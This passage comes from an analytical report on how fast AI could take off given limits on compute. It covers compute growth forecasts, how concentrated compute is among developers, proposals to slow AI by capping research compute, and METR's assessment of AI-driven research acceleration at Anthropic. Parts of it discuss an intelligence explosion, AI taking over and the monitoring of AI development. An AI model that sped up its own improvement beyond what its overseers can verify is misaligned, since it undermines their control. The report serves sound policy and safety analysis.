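| None | 2.2-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 4 months | 2.0-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 8 months | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1 year | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold |

Epoch itself projects slower growth, with the first trillion-dollar cluster arriving around 2035 instead of around 2030. That implies average growth of only 1.5- to 1.6-fold a year. All these rates measure compute by its cost. Computation per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, so the yearly growth factor for the amount of computing would be about 1.3 times as large. Epoch also expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could devote a larger share of their chips to them.

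The predicted slowdown was not clearly visible by late 2026. Total compute had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and the record for the largest data centre was still rising quickly. These figures cover the whole industry rather than one developer, so they test the prediction only indirectly. They are also early, because a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years at that rate of compute growth, and one that began when Epoch published its argument would not be complete until around 2028.

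Epoch was probably wrong about who would wait to invest. AI companies and their investors committed money before they knew the returns, and they signed contracts for memory and logic dies years ahead. Chip and memory makers were more cautious. They held back in 2023 and 2024, so their customers now have to wait for factories. The physical delays Epoch described seem real. If KB Securities is right that AI infrastructure spending will grow 1.6-fold in 2027, that growth would be close to Epoch's projection, though it covers only one year and a different group of companies.

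### How much slower compute growth would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how such a slowdown would affect AI capabilities. METR, where Becker works, measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs to do software tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

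In their model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute. Algorithms improve as researchers spend compute on experiments, although new ideas may become harder to find. Growth in total research and development compute therefore raises the time horizon both through larger training runs and through better algorithms. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates in the past, the model reduces to a simple rule:

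growth rate of the time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

The rule uses logarithmic growth rates. If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, its growth rate halves, because compute then doubles once a year instead of twice. A time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute grows at about its earlier rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay grows to seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

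Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models in which the algorithms stay almost the same while training compute varies. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the model requires over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. When they built this levelling-off into the forecast, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families.

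The larger limitation is that the main model assumes experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms, so no number of AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and rules out a software-only explosion from the start. In a version that includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But this version assumes that the workforce keeps growing at a human pace. The forecast is therefore an estimate of how much a compute bottleneck would slow progress, and can't be evidence that one exists.

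The rule also shows how Epoch's slowdown would affect capabilities. If spending on compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold, while computation per dollar improves as before, the growth rate of compute falls by roughly a third, and a seven-month doubling time becomes about eleven months. AI would still improve every year, but noticeably more slowly.

### Scarcity while supply grows quickly

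Shortages and rising rents show that buyers want more compute than suppliers can provide at the old prices, which can happen even when supply is growing fast. PC Gamer describes a leaked Google slide that called for the company's AI compute to double every six months, or grow fourfold a year. If demand grew fourfold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, the ratio of demand to supply would rise by 60% a year.

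That fits 2026 better than a slowdown in supply does. Growth slowed after 2023 but has since been roughly steady. Packaging plans don't imply a sharp slowdown in 2027 either. TSMC's reported expansion is about 1.5- to 2.1-fold, and performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Together these would let compute output grow roughly 2.5- to 3.4-fold, or somewhat less if newer chips take up more of each wafer. Memory could still keep growth below that. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report a projection of about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times as many as in August 2026. Reaching that number would require memory makers to expand much faster than the 7.5% a year that Maruccia reports, or AI companies to find another way around the shortage.

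Scarcity does mean that supply can't respond quickly to a surge in demand. If AI became able to do all AI research in 2027, its developers would want far more chips, but manufacturers would already have promised most of that year's output. New hardware would keep contributing to progress at roughly the existing rate, but it wouldn't add much to an acceleration. In the earlier example of three years of progress in one, physical compute grew fourfold and software had to double seven times. If physical compute grew 2.6-fold instead, software would have to double between seven and eight times. A single developer could increase its compute faster by taking chips from others (see "How economies of scale and centralisation affect the pace").

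### When AI could speed up production

AI would raise the supply of compute sooner through better chip designs than through new factories. Suppose AI designed a chip that was twice as fast but no harder to produce. The world's stock of compute grows 2.6-fold a year, so factories add about 1.6 units each year for every existing unit. With the better design they would add 3.2, so the stock after a year would be 4.2 units instead of 2.6, or about 60% more. The first of these chips would start work about seven months after TSMC began making them, so the full gain would take more than a year and a half to arrive. The gain would be smaller if the faster chips needed more memory than manufacturers could supply.

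Faster factory construction would take longer to have an effect. Epoch AI suggests that robots might build faster and that AI might improve project designs, but calls this very speculative. TSMC is already expanding faster than it planned in response to demand. By July 2026, its expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times its original estimate. This expansion is still far smaller than the tenfold increase in output that Greenblatt would count as an AI-driven build-up.

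AI would probably first shorten delays that don't involve construction, such as chip testing. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin chips might take up to seven times as long. Faster tests would let manufacturers ship more chips from their existing factories. Construction can sometimes speed up too. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, which shows that a determined company can build much faster than usual. Chip factories are harder to speed up because they need ultra-clean rooms and machines that have typically taken 12 to 18 months to arrive. Even if AI halved a four-year lead time, a factory approved at the end of 2026 would not produce chips until the end of 2028.

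## How economies of scale and centralisation affect the pace

When chips are scarce, progress at the frontier depends partly on who gets them. Large AI companies can more easily pay for research and secure chips, so both tend to be concentrated in a few organisations. This centralisation could slow takeoff or speed it up.

### Why frontier AI favours large companies

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, but the cost of running it rises with each user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $2 billion a year on research and training, spends $20 a year on computing for each user, and charges each user $40 a year.

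| Users | Research and training cost per user | Total cost per user | Company's yearly profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $200 | $220 | −$1.8 billion |
| 100 million | $20 | $40 | 0 |
| 1 billion | $2 | $22 | $18 billion |

The largest company could pay for a research programme nine times as expensive out of one year's profit, while the smallest would need investors just to continue. But gaining users lowers only the fixed costs per user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and training combined. The inference half, about half of its computing costs, would not shrink per user as the company grew.

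Large buyers also have an advantage in a shortage, because they can sign bigger contracts further ahead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic then agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. CNAS warns that rising chip costs could price out smaller buyers such as researchers and scientists.

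Chips also have economies of scale. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that designing a specialised chip pays off only if demand is large enough. It also cites an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that if designs improved more slowly, chipmakers could spread each design's cost over more chips, roughly halving the price of computing.

Money and chips don't guarantee a leading model. Second Thoughts counts five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars such a model costs, but judges that only OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the pace in spring 2026. xAI had so little use for Colossus 1 that it rented the supercomputer to a competitor.

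### How concentrated compute is

According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the cloud companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter.

The companies that build frontier models use a smaller share of compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. The last column shows them as a share of the 16 million H100 equivalents that were probably running at the time.

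| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

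Together they used about 38%. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because outsiders don't know how much of its parent company's compute each one gets.

The leaders' share is probably rising. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and expand theirs a third faster than everyone else. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the total supply of chips.

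Computing power is more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11% by power capacity, which suggests that its chips do less computing per watt. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg based on Epoch's database of notable models.

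### How centralisation could slow takeoff

Fewer organisations may make fewer independent attempts at a hard problem. Suppose five laboratories each try a different approach with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If they merge and management backs only one approach, the chance falls to 20%. If management funds all five, the chance stays at 67%, and the merged laboratory saves the compute that rivals would have spent repeating each other's experiments. Merging therefore slows progress that depends on unusual ideas large organisations neglect, but may speed up progress when compute is the main shortage.

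Competition also discourages caution. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to slow down first. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A single company with a long lead would be under less pressure, but it would still need to want to slow down, and it might fear a foreign rival as much as it had feared a domestic one.

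Centralised projects are also less frequent and larger, so they have long lead times and few investors can pay for them. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers have absorbed everyone else's chips, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if that spending more than doubles every year. If a handful of investors decided to wait, the whole frontier would slow. This matters less for a company that can pay for expansion from revenue, as the largest one in the example can.

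Finally, governments find a few large companies easier to regulate than hundreds of small ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the concentration of compute among the properties that make AI development easier to verify. It is legally harder for the companies to agree among themselves. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that competitors who agree to slow down could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, because a court could see the agreement as restricting output or innovation. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so a joint slowdown would probably need government involvement even if only three companies took part.

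### How centralisation could speed takeoff

A company that controls a large fleet of chips can move them from serving customers to research without asking anyone else. The gain depends on how much of the fleet was already used for research. With its even split between the two uses in 2025, OpenAI could at most double its research and training compute. In the earlier example, three years of progress took a 512-fold increase in effective compute, or nine doublings, and moving the chips would supply one of them.

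If the five developers pooled their compute, they would have about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. Using all of it for research and training would give them about seven times what OpenAI used for those purposes, slightly less than the eightfold increase that made up one ordinary year of progress in the example. Centralisation on this scale would provide a substantial one-time boost, but would fall far short of causing a fast takeoff by itself.

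The boost could be much larger if the owner used the whole pooled fleet for one training run. One estimate is that final runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. At that share, they would have used about 5% of its fleet under the 2025 split, and the pooled fleet could increase training compute about 70-fold. A fast takeoff would then need only about three further doublings from software. But the ratio Whitfill and Wu used implies that final runs took three-quarters of research and development compute, in which case training compute would increase only about ninefold.

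A run of this size would also stop the owner from running experiments and serving customers for months, so it would lose both new software improvements and revenue. The fleets would be hard to combine because they mix Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips in scattered data centres. Centralisation could therefore bring a fast takeoff on existing chips if final training runs now use little of the available compute and the owner already has better software to put into a giant run.

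A leading developer can also use its best model for research before releasing it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to its estimate of the American lead over China because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep models internal for months. This early access speeds up the frontier only if the unreleased model makes research much faster (see "What has been measured inside AI developers").

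A compute bottleneck would make it harder for one company to accelerate on its own and would limit how much control it could have. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If AI also had to improve chip technology, companies and governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would probably share that power.

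### Could one project outrun the rest of the world?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a small team might build an AI that could improve its own design, each improvement helping it find the next, until it surpassed the rest of the world. He expected a few deep insights to matter most. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, for instance, but people have gained far more power over the world.

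Hanson expected powerful AI to require many small innovations and a vast store of knowledge, more than one project could produce. Projects would buy or copy most of what they needed, and their own discoveries would leak to others. AI might greatly speed up economic growth, but across much of the world, as industrialisation did when other countries copied the early leaders.

Leading models need billions of dollars and learn from huge amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's picture better than that of a small team with a brilliant design. But the transformer's wide success partly supports the opposing view, because it shows that a single insight can also produce large gains. It is still disputed whether a leader's discoveries spread to others faster than the leader can build on them.

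Open-weight models offer a test, since anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight ECI points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months would really be nearly eight. Interconnects notes that the ECI tests models in simple standard setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. Even so, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding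 and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

A lag of four to eight months supports Hanson's view of how innovations have spread so far. But the same lag could persist through a fast takeoff, when it would represent more progress. If the leader progressed three times as fast and followers stayed four months behind, they would be missing a year of progress at the old pace. If followers could no longer copy the leader and continued at the old pace, the gap would grow each year by two years of progress at that pace.

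Copying probably explains much of why followers are so close to the leaders. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute, the American laboratories should be about 13 months ahead, but the observed lead is about seven months. IFP attributes most of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Followers also benefit from published research, stolen secrets and training data that gets cheaper after a few months.

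A leader that kept its best models internal would cut off much of this help. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the amount of data distillers obtain by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around the protections. The open-weight lag is therefore evidence against one project outrunning the world while companies sell access to their best models, but it is much weaker evidence about a project that stops selling access and uses those models for its own research.

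### Slowing AI by capping research compute

If compute holds back AI research, governments or companies could slow it by limiting the share of chips that developers use for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes a way to do this. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify whether it helped to improve AI capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify (see "Indicators that would tell the two worlds apart"). The companies would then reduce the share of compute that goes to improving capabilities, which covers experiments, data generation, training and the AI assistants that help with any of these.

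Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They have little confidence in any particular detail and think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

In their example, a company starts by using 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Capping capabilities research at 15% would cut its research compute by a factor of 4.3. But the cap limits only research's share of the fleet, so research compute would return to its old level as the company added chips. The table shows how long this would take if the fleet grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, or 2.6-fold, as the world's total did in the year to mid-2026.

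| Research share before the cap | Cut in research compute | Recovery with 4-fold growth | Recovery with 2.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, roughly OpenAI in 2025 | 3.3-fold | 10 months | 15 months |
| 64%, Larsen and Dean's example | 4.3-fold | 13 months | 18 months |

If capability grows in proportion to the growth of compute, as in the rule by Whitfill and colleagues, a capped developer would eventually follow its old path about a year late. One year is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay if compute is the only constraint. The estimate would change if AI systems doing research sped up progress, because each month of lost research could then mean losing much more progress than a month produces today.

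*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a loss of compute would slow takeoff. It compares a developer whose compute stays fixed with one that loses 90% of the compute it uses for experiments, AI researchers and training runs. In the model, the second developer takes about six times as long to make the same progress, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

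The slowdown has two causes in this model. The developer has less compute with which to discover better software, and less with which to train models using that software. To reach a given capability, it must make up for the missing training compute with better software than it would otherwise have needed, and software gets harder to improve as it advances. If *k* is the factor by which compute falls and *r* is the returns to software research, the result is approximately

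slowdown = *k*^((1 + *a* × *r*)/(1 + *r*))

Here *a* is the percentage by which research effort falls when compute falls by 1%. When *r* is close to 0, a tenfold cut slows progress tenfold. With *r* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, the same cut slows progress about 5.6-fold, close to the post's median.

For the 4.3-fold cut in Larsen and Dean's example, the same values make progress about 3 times slower. Progress would be 4.3 times slower if research depended entirely on compute (*a* = 1), and still 2.1 times slower if it did not depend on compute at all (*a* = 0), because the cap also applies to training. The cap would therefore slow takeoff even if labour could easily replace experiments. It also limits the number of AI researchers. A successful cap would show that AI development needs compute, but not that experiments are the bottleneck.

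These numbers come from a model, and the post's value for *a* is based on a survey of AI researchers. Nobody knows whether *a* stays constant across such a large cut. The cut would slow progress less if developers could keep improving models without much new training, for example with better tools. They might also find efficient methods they had neglected while chips were plentiful, as *Cruxes for overhang* suggests.

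The cap could also partly offset its own effect. In the version of the example that allows about 20% for capabilities, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. If customers want that much more, the extra revenue can buy more chips, and the research allowance grows with the fleet. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a fixed limit on total research compute, which would not grow with the fleet.

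Even a cap that works may add most of its time too early. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from AI Futures Project, would set minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, but most of the time this adds would come while AI is still relatively weak. The group considers time more valuable later, when AI is more dangerous and could also do more to help with safety. It proposes an alternative that would have more effect in a fast takeoff, under which developers could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. However, compute shares are easier to verify because an auditor doesn't have to judge what each model is doing.

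The end of a cap could cause a surge. A company that had complied by switching chips from research to serving customers could switch them back within days, raising research from 15% to 64% of its compute. If its fleet had grown fourfold during the cap, it would then have four times as much research compute as before it. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements, which might last for years and leave large amounts of compute ready for a very fast takeoff if they collapsed. A domestic cap might have to end sooner because China could catch up. The group estimates that this would take about a year if American development stopped completely, though ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to shrink the US lead by less than many people assume, since Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

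## What has been measured inside AI developers

How fast takeoff could go depends partly on how much AI already speeds up research, and AI companies hold most of the data on that speedup. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, gives outsiders their most detailed view so far.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon end it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

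The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared with it: benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, headcounts, training compute, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together, so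 publishing it might not have settled the matter.

Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

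### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also took into account evidence it couldn't publish.

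METR argued that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would probably have to increase remarkably. The argument appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of part of the assessment. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe the twofold figure, but the team still disagreed.

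The 95% interval also reflects only one way of analysing the scores. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, or about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace in one year. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

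Much of the case for a lasting acceleration comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Someone looking only at public models could argue, thezvi concedes, that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise hadn't changed. The three unreleased models make this harder to argue, but outsiders cannot test them.

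The choice of baseline matters too. Epoch AI studied acceleration across several developers by comparing eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted later results. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for other models, with a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived. Several curves that steepen over time also predicted the data well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

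Reasoning models arrived in 2024, so METR's baseline probably includes some months of the slower trend. Part of Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025 could come from moving fully onto the faster trend. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration.

Benchmarks may also overstate how much AI is improving in general. The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's study focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. The fourth measure used WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration on this measure, although it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. METR likewise limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, but it also gives reasons it might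 be underestimating the acceleration. Some growth rates have recently risen further, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. According to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, the reasoning is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted (*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Anthropic redacted most of the argument behind the 80% figure, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

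Staff report much larger gains, but this evidence is less reliable. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

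Another estimate comes from the amount of code engineers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR modeled how such an increase would affect research output. If new code is as good and as concise as old code, all the models in Kwa (2026) imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The gain is smaller if Claude writes longer code than a person would for the same job.

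OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run finished models. These results fit what Anthropic's researchers told METR. They said AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though they saw "signs of life".

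### Training compute and experiment compute

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its public findings don't rule out that Anthropic used more compute for experiments, so Rodriguez's description of the result as ruling out "more computing power" is too broad.

Tadepalli (2026) argues that it probably did, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, a reply he posted on 28 November. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

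software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If AI doubles what researchers get done and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

But the developer now has a reason to add compute. In this formula, the progress gained from one more unit of compute is proportional to (labour/compute)^0.55, so doubling labour multiplies that gain by 1.46. If the price of compute stays the same, the developer should keep adding compute until the gain per unit returns to its old level, which happens once compute has doubled too. Progress is then twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%.

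Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the result as 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with the remaining 20% unexplained.

This depends on Anthropic being able to buy extra compute at a constant price. In practice, it has to outbid others for scarce chips or take them from customers and training, so each additional chip may cost more than the last. The table shows how the division changes under the same formula if this marginal cost rises as Anthropic adds compute.

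| Rise in marginal cost when compute doubles | Extra compute if AI doubles labour | AI's share of the gain from labour and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5-fold | 40% | 72% | 57% |
| 2-fold | 28% | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 23% | 81% | 64% |
| No extra compute available | 0% | 100% | 80% |

According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the combined gain from labour and compute, which is the share shown in the table, reaches 80% only if marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. With the same rise in cost, AI's share of the whole acceleration is also 80% if experiment compute makes up all of METR's non-AI part, but about 64% if that part has other causes, such as new data.

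Cost is unlikely to have stayed constant in a year when Anthropic was rationing customers' access, so 44% is probably too low. But if METR's other causes account for 20%, AI accounts for all of the remaining 80% only if Anthropic added no experiment compute beyond its earlier trend. Barlark describes two more ways AI could account for a larger share, and Tadepalli rejects both.

Anthropic may have been slow to move compute into research. AI could have reached 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds such a slow adjustment implausible because he expects frontier companies to reconsider their compute allocation every month.

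Labour's weight might also be higher than the formula assumes, at 0.9 for example, but Epoch AI's spending estimates suggest it is less than half. They put staff costs below the cost of research compute, and a company that spends efficiently under this formula divides its budget in proportion to the weights.

If labour and compute are complements, compute deserves more of the credit. Barlark reports that in that case AI's share stays below 75% even if marginal cost quadruples with each doubling. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying they are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

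OpenAI's survey offers a rough check on the weights. It asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. If the agents make up for losing 40% of the staff, they multiply labour by about 1.7. In Greenblatt's formula, the two answers are consistent only if compute has a weight of about 0.59 and labour 0.41. At constant cost, these weights would reduce AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to about a third. However, researchers may have considered what they could spare for three months rather than how research works in the long run. Their answers also imply a far smaller gain from AI than the twelvefold figure in Anthropic's polls.

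The largest gap in Tadepalli's argument is that he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Experiment compute was already growing before October 2025, and only growth beyond that trend can explain an acceleration. Neither Anthropic nor METR has published the figures needed to tell whether that growth sped up.

METR looked for signs of a shortage and, according to the passages thezvi quotes, saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this assessment, and says its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is consistent with Tadepalli's view, because if Anthropic can keep buying compute for experiments, it won't run short, but compute will still be responsible for part of the speed-up.

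AI's share also depends on what counts as its contribution. On Tadepalli's own argument, Anthropic added compute because AI had made compute more useful. Without AI, the company would have had neither the extra labour nor a reason to add the compute, so one could fairly credit AI with both. METR's 80% can therefore be a reasonable answer to what would have happened without AI. Tadepalli's smaller share is more useful for predicting what AI could do on a fixed stock of chips. It also supports his policy conclusion that restricting research compute would slow AI.

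### What Anthropic has said about its own pace

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Overall capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it reaches this threshold.

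Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version.

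METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so publicly stating that the factor was below two gave a false impression of precision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

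In November, Anthropic said in the documents for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Tadepalli's argument makes the second condition harder to judge. METR's data support a pace of about twice the baseline, but if AI accounts for only 44% of the acceleration, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.4 times the baseline.

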